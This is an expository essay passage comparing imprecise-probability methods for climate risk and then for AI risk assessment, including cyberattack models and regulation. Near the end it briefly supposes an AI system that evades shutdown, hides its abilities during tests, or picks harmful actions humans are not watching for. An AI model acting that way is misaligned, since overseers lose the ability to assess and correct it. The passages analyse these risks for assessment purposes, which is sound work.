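Dempster's rule gives near-certainty because it treats the experts as independent, although they share data and models. Keeping every value that any expert supports excludes nothing. The rule for schools is a reasonable compromise in principle, and its advantage is that a theory gains nothing from having many followers. But its output here is almost vacuous, and it depends on how the experts are grouped. Ha-Duong grouped them by the shape of their distributions. When he merged the two schools with the widest distributions, the upper probability of a climate sensitivity above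 4.5°C fell from 61% to 15%.

The form of the inputs mattered even more. When Ha-Duong applied the same rule to the experts' original probabilities, it produced a belief of 79% that climate sensitivity was below 1.5°C, the view of the lone dissenter. Precise distributions conflict almost everywhere, so combining them within each larger school put between 86% and nearly 100% of its mass on the empty set. The dissenter's school had no other members, so it lost no mass to internal conflict.

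His opinion has since lost support. In 2007 the IPCC raised the lower end of the likely range to 2°C and judged a value below 1.5°C very unlikely. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) still describes the eventual warming as not precisely known, but lists several types of evidence that can constrain it, including past climates, the physics of the processes involved and recent temperature observations. Climate scientists can therefore check expert opinion against evidence as it slowly accumulates.

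### Bounds on tipping points

A much larger survey asked experts for bounds directly. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, questioned 52 scientists between October 2005 and April 2006 about large changes that a small amount of extra warming might set off. Forty-three gave probability intervals for one or more of five events:

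- a near-shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north
- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- the loss of at least half of the Amazon rainforest
- a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions in the Pacific.

Because an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt, the experts answered questions about whether each event would be triggered, meaning that it would start or become inevitable. They did this for three paths of warming up to 2200, which reached less than 2°C, 2 to 4°C, and more than 4°C above the temperature in 2000.

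The questionnaire was designed to prevent overconfidence by having experts start from the extremes and narrow their range of probabilities. Each expert first said whether triggering an event was more or less probable than not triggering it. They then crossed out verbal labels, such as "very unlikely", that did not fit their beliefs, and only then gave a cautious lower and upper probability. Software checked the answers for consistency, and experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

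A third of the intervals covered at least half the scale from 0 to 1. Experts gave a lower probability of zero in 71% of cases for the lowest warming path, 33% for the middle one and 10% for the highest. Kriegler and colleagues regard these zeros as a safeguard, because asking about a disaster can itself make people think it more probable. An expert who can answer "0 to 0.3" can register concern without claiming that the event has any definite chance.

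To combine the answers, they averaged the lower probabilities and, separately, the upper probabilities from the best-informed experts on each event. They had no record of the experts' past accuracy to base weights on, and they doubted that equal weights expressed this ignorance well. So they also let each expert's weight vary from zero to twice an equal share, and took the lowest and highest results.

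Suppose four experts give lower probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Equal weights give a combined lower probability of 0.25. If the weights can vary, the lowest result is 0.05, with half the weight on each of the two lowest answers. The union of the experts' sets would give 0, because one expert gave 0.

Experts also estimated how much triggering one event would change the probability of another. In seven of the 12 pairs where most experts expected some effect, they expected one event to make the other more likely. Kriegler and colleagues used this information to calculate bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events.

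| Warming above 2000 | Equal weights | Varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10 to 86% | 0 to about 100% |
| 2 to 4°C | 36 to about 100% | 16 to about 100% |
| More than 4°C | 69 to about 100% | 56 to about 100% |

The upper bounds are almost uninformative, but the lower bounds are useful. Even with varying weights, every probability in the range for 2 to 4°C of warming exceeds 10%, which is enough to justify a policy that is worth its cost above that threshold. Walley's model could not support this conclusion because its lower bound is 0. For comparison, one prominent economic assessment put the probability of a catastrophic loss of a quarter of world output at only 1.2% for 2.5°C of warming and 6.8% for 6°C. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how large the economic losses from these five events would be.

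However, the lower bounds rest only on the experts' judgement. Participation was voluntary, so the survey may have attracted scientists who were already worried. The result is also an average, and some experts who answered zero disagree with it. The 16% is therefore a cautious summary of what a group believed in 2006, and a well-informed sceptic could reasonably reject it.

It may still be a better summary than a survey of single probabilities would have given. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* describes an experiment that used choices to examine what experts know about climate sensitivity. It concludes that existing surveys may understate the experts' uncertainty, because standard methods assume that a probability distribution can represent each expert's knowledge.

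More recent studies of tipping points often give one number. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* uses a model of four connected systems, run with 11,000 combinations of settings for each temperature path, and defines the risk as the percentage of runs in which at least one system tipped. This method accounts for many unknowns, but it represents ignorance about thresholds as a frequency of runs, and the percentage depends on which settings the researchers sampled. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* tests this kind of dependence. Its estimated chances of passing the thresholds for Greenland and for Arctic summer sea ice changed when the researchers replaced their assumed distributions with uniform ones, and they acknowledge that the true distributions are unknown.

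### A possibility distribution for sea level

Le Cozannet and colleagues examined how much the IPCC's 2013 estimate of sea-level rise excludes, starting from its likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres. The method for an expert's nested intervals gives every value inside this range a possibility of 1 and every value outside it a possibility of one third.

There must be a physical limit to how far the sea can rise by 2100, but IPCC authors had not given one. Le Cozannet and colleagues found three candidates in other research, 1.5, 2 and 5 metres. They made a possibility distribution for each and averaged the three using weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which were meant to reflect how much scientific agreement each limit had.

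Above the likely range, the averaged grade falls in steps:

- up to 1.5 metres, all three distributions allow the value, so its grade is 1/3
- from 1.5 to 2 metres, only the second and third do, so its grade is 1/3 × (0.4 + 0.1), or about 0.17
- from 2 to 5 metres, only the third does, so its grade is 1/3 × 0.1, or about 0.033.

The upper probability of a rise above 2 metres is therefore 3.3%. Le Cozannet and colleagues compared their bounds with three published probability distributions consistent with the IPCC's range. They then repeated the calculation with weights of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01.

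| Rise by 2100 above | Published distributions | Possibility, weight of 0.1 on 5 m | Possibility, weight of 0.01 on 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3.1 to 18% | 0 to 33% | 0 to 33% |
| 1.5 m | 0 to 1.3% | 0 to 17% | 0 to 6.6% |
| 2 m | 0 to 0.26% | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 0.33% |
| 3 m | 0 to 0.033% | 0 to 3.3% | 0 to 0.33% |

They argue that the range of 0 to 3.3% is more realistic than 0.26% because it depends on knowledge and "not on subjective choices" such as the shape of a distribution. This is convincing for a rise above 1 metre, where the 33% follows from the meaning of "likely", but much less so for 2 metres, where the bound is a third of the weight the analyst gives to the 5-metre limit. A weight of 0.01 would give a bound of 0.33%, hardly above the published 0.26%. Merging the three distributions by taking the highest grade, without weights, would give a bound of 33%.

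Le Cozannet and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are subjective and uncertain, but reply that their range is wider than the published one under both sets of weights. That is true, yet a coastal engineer cares whether the bound is 0.33%, 3.3% or 33%, and the IPCC's range is not enough to determine which it is.

They also observe that the published distributions lie towards the lower end of what the bounds allow, and suggest that scientists may have censored themselves. This is weak evidence of self-censorship, because the bounds contain every distribution that the likely range and the assumed limits permit, including one that puts a third of its probability just below the highest limit. Few scientists would choose such a distribution, even if they felt free to say what they believed.

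The original article gave a minimum sea-level rise of 15 centimetres by 2100 and explained it as a continuation of the current rate of 3.4 millimetres a year. That rate would produce about 36 centimetres. According to the later *Corrigendum to the minimum bounds for future sea-level rise*, 15 centimetres instead corresponds to a return to the slower rates of the 20th century. The mistake did not affect the results, because both values are below every threshold in the comparison. Le Cozannet, Durand and colleagues (2018), in *Global possibilistic sea-level projections and their regional implications*, later extended the approach to separate regions by joint propagation and found that ignorance about the components of sea-level rise affects the tropics most.

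### What readers made of "likely"

All these calculations depend on knowing what "likely" means, and few readers did. The 2013 projections took the range containing the middle 90% of model results but called it only "likely", because the models might share errors that their spread did not reveal. A letter to *Science* from the same scientists put the probability of a result outside the range at roughly one-third. Their "likely" therefore meant about 66%, while the official definition is at least 66%.

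Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that relied on these projections and had no IPCC authors. Four treated the range as having a 90% probability, one used the official definition, and none used the meaning the IPCC authors had intended.

This misreading understates the risk of a large rise. If the probability outside the range is split evenly between its two ends, the chance of a rise above 0.98 metres is about 17% on the intended reading and 5% on that of the regional assessments. In the possibility distribution, the upper bound on the probability of a rise above 2 metres would fall from 3.3% to 1%. A footnote in the summary for policymakers mentioned how the range had been derived, but it seems to have added to the confusion.

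The IPCC also warned in 2013 that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre to sea level rise, though probably not more. Four of the five regional assessments made some allowance for such a collapse, but only one cited the IPCC's warning as the reason. Kopp and colleagues conclude that important doubts have to appear in the tables and figures that planners copy, because caveats in the surrounding text tend to get lost.

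Some American states had already tried this. In 2017 California's scientists published several points on a probability distribution, alongside an extreme scenario with no probability. State officials then marked which columns planners should use and reserved the extreme scenario for decisions that called for the greatest caution. In 2019 New Jersey's panel summarised several distributions with a p-box. Its table gave a low sea level with more than an 83% chance of being exceeded and a high one with less than a 17% chance. In both states, scientists let officials decide how cautious to be, as Hill recommends.

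### Two p-boxes in the Sixth Assessment Report

IPCC authors adopted p-boxes for the Sixth Assessment Report of 2021. They calculated four probability distributions for sea-level rise, each based on a different treatment of the ice sheets. Two used results from large groups of ice-sheet models. A third used a single Antarctic model that includes marine ice-cliff instability, in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight after the floating shelves in front of them have disappeared. The fourth used a structured survey of experts.

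The authors drew one p-box around the first two distributions, with medium confidence, and a wider one around all four, with low confidence. Their likely range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile in the medium-confidence box. If one distribution has these percentiles at 0.5 and 0.8 metres and the other has them at 0.6 and 1.0 metres, the combined range is 0.5 to 1.0 metres. Both distributions give that range a probability of at least 66%, which again matches the official meaning of "likely".

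For very high emissions, the likely range of sea level rise in 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The range from the low-confidence box is 0.63 to 1.60 metres, with no likelihood term attached. Both ranges appear in the main tables. The difference grows with time. By 2300, the model with ice-cliff instability gives a rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods give 1.7 to 6.3 metres, so the ranges do not overlap.

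Kopp and colleagues, several of whom worked on the report, call the width of a p-box a measure of ambiguity. That holds only if the distributions inside the box represent the whole range of reasonable opinion. The medium-confidence box is narrow partly because it omits processes that some or all of its models cannot simulate. The report therefore adds the second box and a confidence label, an approach that resembles Hill's nested credal sets. Planners can use the narrow box for a cheap, adjustable project and the wide one for siting a power station.

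The summary for policymakers shows the top of the low-confidence range as a dashed curve and unfortunately labels it a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline. The IPCC defines that phrase to cover outcomes "whose probability of occurrence is low or not well known". Ice-cliff collapse belongs to the second group, because nobody can say how probable it is. But a reader who sees only the label will conclude that scientists have found the collapse improbable, as readers of the first three reports would have.

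Past revisions are a reason to be careful with likelihood labels. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* notes that successive IPCC reports have raised the likelihood of large, abrupt changes in the climate.

### One distribution, or only possibilities?

Some scientists think two boxes leave readers too much work. *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise* (Grandey et al., 2024) combines the ice-sheet models and the expert survey behind the Sixth Assessment Report into one distribution. For high emissions, it gives a 90% probability of a rise between 0.5 and 1.9 metres by 2100.

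The fused distribution is easier to use, because an engineer can read off a 5% chance of more than 1.9 metres and calculate whether a higher wall is worth the cost. It is also safer than planning with the likely range alone, which stops at 1.01 metres. But fusion requires a rule for how much the less trusted sources should count, just as Le Cozannet and colleagues had to choose a weight for their 5-metre limit. If one source gives a 1% chance of some extreme rise and another gives 20%, the fused figure could be 3%, 10.5% or 18%, depending on the weights. Publishing the fused distribution together with the two boxes would let readers see the disagreement, but it would add another set of numbers to explain.

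The philosophers Betz, in *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), and Katzav, in *The epistemology of climate models and some of its implications* (2014), argue for the opposite course. They doubt that climate models can support probabilities of this kind. Every model simplifies the climate, and modelling groups share many assumptions, so the spread of their results is not a random sample of possible futures. On this view, a simulation can at best show that an outcome is possible, meaning consistent with what scientists know. Finding the outcome in 20 models rather than two would not show that it is more likely.

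This amounts to possibility theory with only two grades, "ruled out" and "not ruled out". It corrects a mistake in the early IPCC reports. A model that produces a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet gives some reason to think one is possible, but if a model leaves out the relevant physics, its failure to produce a collapse is no evidence against one.

The drawback is that a planner then has no reason to treat a rise of 1 metre differently from one of 5 metres, unless someone can rule out the larger figure. She would have to build for the worst case or choose a height on other grounds. This approach seems too sceptical about the better-understood causes of sea-level rise. The expansion of warming water and the melting of mountain glaciers account for more than three-quarters of the rise since 1900, and scientists have long records of both. But "not ruled out" may be the most anyone can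 say about the collapse of ice cliffs, for which the few available projections for 2300 differ by several metres.

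## How the formalisms fit AI risk assessment

Researchers who quantify AI risk have mostly kept to ordinary probability, though their evidence is often as thin as the evidence on ice cliffs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) says that credal networks and Dempster-Shafer theory represent ranges of belief cleanly, but it uses Bayesian networks, partly because the alternatives can be demanding to compute. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

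### From an expert's range to a single curve

Murray and colleagues at the AI safety organisation SaferAI developed their method on cyberattacks. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They model a small number of the 560 combinations their categories allow. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.

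They first estimate these quantities without AI, then ask experts how the figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could do every task on a test up to a certain difficulty. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them.

The possibility distributions for sea level and arrival dates started from intervals with a stated confidence. Murray and colleagues instead fit a smooth probability curve to each such interval from an expert, which adds information the expert did not give, and then run a Monte Carlo simulation.

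Analysts also have to assume how the quantities in the simulation vary together. Suppose an attack needs four steps to succeed, and each step's probability could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Multiplying the four lowest values, and then the four highest, gives a range of 0.16% to 13% for the whole attack. If a simulation treats all values in each interval as equally likely and draws the four independently, 90% of results fall between about 0.8% and 5.7%. If the four probabilities instead rise and fall together because they depend on a single skill of the AI system, 90% of results fall between about 0.2% and 11%.

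Murray and colleagues partly address this problem. They take every value in a run from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together, and they can add a shared cause to the network. But they do not model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people.

Most current models also assume that their quantities are independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts. The paper considers this assumption rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at helping that software avoid detection. Modelling the connections is laborious, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten quantities form 45. It may also introduce new quantities that are just as uncertain.

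Calculating with the lowest and highest figures avoids those extra quantities and takes little computing for this kind of model. When an attack consists of steps that must all succeed, or of alternative routes to the same goal, raising any step's probability never lowers the attack's overall probability. An analyst can therefore find both ends of the range by running the model twice, once with all the lowest figures and once with all the highest. The objection that imprecise methods take too much computing is fair for large networks with complicated dependencies, but weak for models like these.

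The larger burden is on the experts, who may need up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried a large language model as a substitute, giving it five profiles of cybersecurity experts and averaging the answers. Averaging is the right choice here because five profiles of one model are closer to one source of evidence than to five independent ones. Jackson and colleagues worry that such estimates are circular, since they come from the same kind of system as those being assessed.

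Human experts seem to hold usable opinions about cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to one reviewer, and he objected to all three false ones. One reviewer is slight evidence, but the result contrasts with the survey on human extinction in which the median answer fell sharply when the format changed.

Nobody can check the final estimates against past catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and possibly averaging the results with weights based on each model's predictive skill. Weather forecasters can measure that skill every day, but without past AI catastrophes the weights would be guesses, and the average would hide the differences between the models' results. More usefully, Jackson and colleagues also point out that two models may give very different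 damage estimates and still both show that one safeguard reduces the damage more than another. That is enough to choose between the safeguards if they cost the same.

### What regulators ask for

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, come closer to the imprecise methods. They adapt a technique that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, but ask assessors for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. They compare this approach with probability bounds analysis, the engineering method that uses p-boxes.

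Multiplying bands produces a wider range. In the method Murray and colleagues describe, the probability of a harmful scenario is the chance that an AI system has a capability, times the chance that someone misuses it, times the chance that harm follows. If each of these lies between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range covers three bands, so an assessor who reports only one needs a further reason for choosing it.

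The law gives little guidance on which form to use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. The phrase leaves room for a probability, a range or a level such as "high". California's Senate Bill 53 covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage but, according to Jackson and colleagues, does not specify how probable the harm must be.

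*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The paper also observes that nuclear power, aviation and three other industries combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against certain failures. Such guarantees are hard to give for current AI systems, because developers train them on data instead of designing each part.

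A regulator with a fixed limit could easily work with ranges. If the limit is 1%, a system with a risk of 0.2% to 0.6% passes and one with a risk of 2% to 9% fails. For a range of 0.2% to 9%, which includes the limit, lawmakers would have to decide whether the system passes. A single estimate of 0.9% would let the system pass without anyone having to decide how to treat the uncertainty.

The greater difficulty is that many current estimates are closer to lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues explain that a model covers only some of the ways harm could happen, so its total may omit much of the risk. Such an estimate can show that a system exceeds a limit, but not that it is safe.

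### Asking for the evidence on each side

The fullest proposal for applying belief functions to AI catastrophe is *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

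The answers form a triplet [C, N, I] that sums to 1, where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. C and N are the masses on the two outcomes, and I is the mass on the whole frame, so the belief in catastrophe is C and its plausibility is C + I. For the partly hidden die, with a star as the event, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

In Lohn's main example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent.

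| Meaning of the remainder | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

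This is a good reason to ask the extra questions. An analyst who hears only "15%" and "20%" could report a belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, and the choice of combination rule accounts for little of that difference.

Lohn applies the same idea to the gap between sceptics and people worried about AI, whose probabilities are given as 0.001 and 0.25, a 250-fold difference. These are the medians from the start of the 2024 adversarial collaboration, not its final ones. Lohn at one point describes them as probabilities of extinction, although the study also counted a lasting collapse of civilisation.

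The two groups could have the same belief in catastrophe. In Lohn's illustration, the sceptics' triplet is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's is [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence for safety and about how much anyone knows. But given the arguments each side found persuasive, Lohn expects that C was higher in the concerned group and N was higher among the sceptics. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, so the actual figures are unknown.

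### Problems with the arithmetic

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by dividing C by C + N. This is normalised belief, the conversion that gave an absurd result when an assessor split safety into two outcomes. It turns [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into 0.25, even though 99.6% of the mass is ignorance. The pignistic conversion, which divides ignorance equally, gives 0.499, and normalised plausibility gives almost the same value.

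Lohn adds that, in Bayesian terms, ignorance acts as a uniform prior of 0.5. But combining that triplet with an even prior by Dempster's rule also gives about 0.50, not 0.25. The formula leaves ignorance out. If an expert has slight evidence for catastrophe and none against, with the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives catastrophe a probability of 1. If an expert has no evidence either way, the formula requires dividing zero by zero.

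The two-group illustration depends on this formula. With the pignistic conversion, the sceptics' triplet gives 25% and the concerned group's gives 50%, so the gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold. People who say 0.1% therefore probably don't mean that they lack half of what they would need to know, at least if they divide their ignorance evenly between the outcomes.

The pignistic conversion summarizes the triplet no better than Lohn's formula does. If an expert says 20% and an analyst considers her 30% reliable, the triplet becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Lohn's formula still gives 20%, as if her reliability did not matter. The pignistic conversion gives 41%, so doubting a fairly reassuring expert roughly doubles the reported risk. It would be safer to give the minister the triplet.

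Dempster's rule also implicitly assumes that both experts started from 50%. Its result of 0.042 is lower than either expert's figure because the rule treats both as having moved down from 50% on separate evidence of safety. If both had started from 10%, the evidence would have raised their estimates, and Bayes' rule would give a combined probability of 28%. An analyst who combines experts' estimates in this way therefore has to know what each expert believed before seeing the evidence.

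Suppose ten experts each assign a belief of 0.15 to a catastrophe and leave the other 0.85 uncommitted, to represent ignorance. Dempster's rule, which assumes their evidence is independent, gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 0.80. But if all ten have read the same arguments, they are like witnesses repeating one rumour, and the combined belief should stay at 0.15.

Lohn recognises this problem and recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. With two equally weighted experts, the analyst multiplies the matching parts of their triplets, takes the square root of each product and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Pooling ten identical triplets, each weighted one-tenth, gives the same triplet.

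However, this method gives bad results if the experts treat the remainder differently. Suppose the first expert's triplet is [0.15, 0, 0.85] and the second's is [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Every product except the one for catastrophe is zero, so pooling makes catastrophe certain, although neither expert put more than 20% on it. This is Zadeh's problem of the two doctors again. Replacing each zero with 0.01, and subtracting 0.01 from the largest figure in each triplet, still gives a belief in catastrophe of 49%. Dempster's rule gives a more sensible 23% for the original pair.

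Lohn justifies logarithmic pooling by a property called external Bayesianity, but wrongly describes it as meaning that the order in which an analyst combines experts does not matter. In Lohn's example, two experts either pool with each other before a third joins, or each pool with the third first. With equal weights at every step, the third expert gets half the weight either way. The same is true of ordinary averaging, so the example does not distinguish the two methods.

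A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if experts who all see the same evidence get the same answer whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose one expert puts a catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Logarithmic pooling gives 50% in either order. Averaging gives 77% if they average first and 50% if they update first. Logarithmic pooling therefore has an advantage for a panel that meets repeatedly, because the panel's answer will not depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after the meeting.

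Lohn also acknowledges that the various rules can give "strange and varied outcomes" and that belief and plausibility are not always bounds on a probability. He notes that asking experts for these values, like asking them for a probability, is an attempt to quantify the unknowable. Experts have had less practice with belief and plausibility, which may make their estimates less accurate, though people may find it easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what the expert says. That advantage is doubtful here, because no expert has a track record on AI catastrophes. Lohn mainly aims for clearer communication rather than accuracy, and he accepts that probability may turn out to be the best tool.

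He also suggests that large plausibilities might motivate stronger action on AI, but they would be a poor reason to act. A plausibility of 0.997 may mean only that nobody has found evidence of safety, and a danger from delaying AI could have the same plausibility if nobody had studied it.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

Every formalism in this comparison starts from a frame, the set of possibilities under consideration. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that specifying this set is the central difficulty with advanced AI, because analysts cannot assign probabilities to disasters they have not thought of. They divide possible disasters into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those known only to God.

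Their remedy is to move disasters from the last group into the second. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance specialists estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. They then publish the results and start on another story. The model for this is an American terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, given the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction.

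In their mathematical model, each type of disaster adds its frequency times its average loss to the total risk. Suppose an imagined disaster would happen once in 200 years and cost $100 billion, an average loss of $500 million a year. An analyst who does no such exercise but has a 40% chance of thinking of the disaster anyway will count only $200 million a year on average, underestimating the risk by $300 million a year.

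This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues measure her error against the specialists' estimates, not against the true risk, and they assume in the basic model that the specialists' errors average to zero. No real event corrects estimates of an imaginary disaster, so the specialists' estimates could all be too high or too low. Keeping the specialists separate from the storytellers should help, because people who didn't write a frightening story have less reason to find it probable. Carpenter and colleagues also find that the exercise can raise a false alarm if the specialists are themselves too anxious.

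Carpenter and colleagues leave disasters that no one has imagined out of their estimate, and warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what is left. They add that a badly aligned AI system might choose a harmful action precisely because humans had not thought of it and were not watching for it, a problem with no equivalent in flood or earthquake insurance.

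An assessor can overlook a route to catastrophe even when the frame contains only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". Bayesian networks can account for this with a standard device called a leak term, which represents all the causes the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they have not included every path.

An analyst could give the leak a range instead. Suppose a model has two independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 10%, and u is the probability that some unlisted route, independent of these two, leads there. The total is

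1 − (1 − u) × 0.9 × 0.9.

If u is zero, the total is 19%. If u could be anything from 0 to 30%, the total is between 19% and 43%. If the analyst knows nothing about u, the range is 19% to 100%. The listed routes are therefore enough to set a lower bound, but any upper bound below 100% depends on a judgement about routes missing from the list.

For common harms, experience could inform that judgement. If 3 of 50 serious cyberattacks in one year matched none of the scenarios analysts had listed the year before, the share of unlisted attacks would be around 6%. Wisakanto and colleagues propose lengthening the list by working systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world instead of starting from familiar scenarios. Neither approach can bound the chance of a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

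### Matching the tool to the evidence

AI risks differ so much in their evidence that one formalism is unlikely to suit them all.

| Risk | Main evidence | Most suitable representation |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in cyberattacks | Incident records, tests of how much AI helps attackers | Probability distributions and p-boxes, propagated jointly |
| Loss of control | Theoretical arguments, tests of AI systems | Belief functions for the evidence, a credal set for decisions |
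| Arrival date of a capability | Trends, experts' intervals | Possibility distributions or p-boxes |

Cyberattacks most resemble the engineering problems. Suppose records show that attackers got past a certain defence in 3 of 40 attempts. Walley's model for counts, with s = 2, puts the chance of success next time between 7% and 12%. If experts think a new AI system would multiply that chance by between 1 and 3, the range becomes 7% to 36%. Ten times as many records with the same success rate would narrow the range to 7% to 24%. With only the original 40 records, a study that compared attackers with and without the AI system and narrowed the multiplier to between 1.5 and 2 would give a slightly narrower range, 11% to 24%.

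The records have weaknesses. Jackson and colleagues report that sources disagree widely about damage, and that databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part. As more attackers use AI, estimating how often they would succeed without it will become harder. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. That bound applies to the recent past and may not hold for attackers with more capable AI systems.

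Loss of control has no such record. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is no baseline risk without AI to start from, and Jackson and colleagues say that the lack of historical parallels makes it even harder to list possible scenarios. Much of the evidence consists of arguments and pass-or-fail tests of AI systems.

Belief functions suit tests of an AI system's abilities well because a test, like a witness, can be unreliable. Suppose assessors consider a test 70% reliable at revealing whether a system can evade shutdown, and the system shows no such ability. The result assigns a mass of 0.7 to "it lacks the ability" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. A second independent, equally reliable test with the same result raises that belief to 0.91.

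The two tests may not be independent, though. If there is a 20% chance that the system is hiding its abilities in every test, much as one dog might have fooled both Betty and Sally, the belief falls to 0.73, and further tests cannot raise it above 0.8. Murray and colleagues expect that if they modelled the chance that testers have missed a system's real abilities, it would outweigh every other quantity in their network. Research on detecting concealment would then be worth more than another round of ordinary tests.

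Theoretical arguments are harder to treat as independent witnesses, because many experts draw on the same few arguments. An assessor could ask Lohn's two questions about each argument separately and publish the answers without combining them. A government that has to compare the risk with a break-even point still needs bounds on a probability. A credal set on a chain of conditional steps like Carlsmith's is easier to interpret for this purpose than a belief function, provided assessors give their reasons for each range and allow for routes to catastrophe outside the chain.

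Possibility theory is best suited to forecasting when an AI capability will arrive. Experts find it natural to give intervals for arrival dates, an assessor can include "never" among the outcomes, and the forecasts can eventually be checked, unless the capability never arrives. Forecasters could therefore learn how wide their intervals need to be. They might also learn in which direction to widen them, since both outcomes that fell outside Todd's intervals came from faster progress than he expected.
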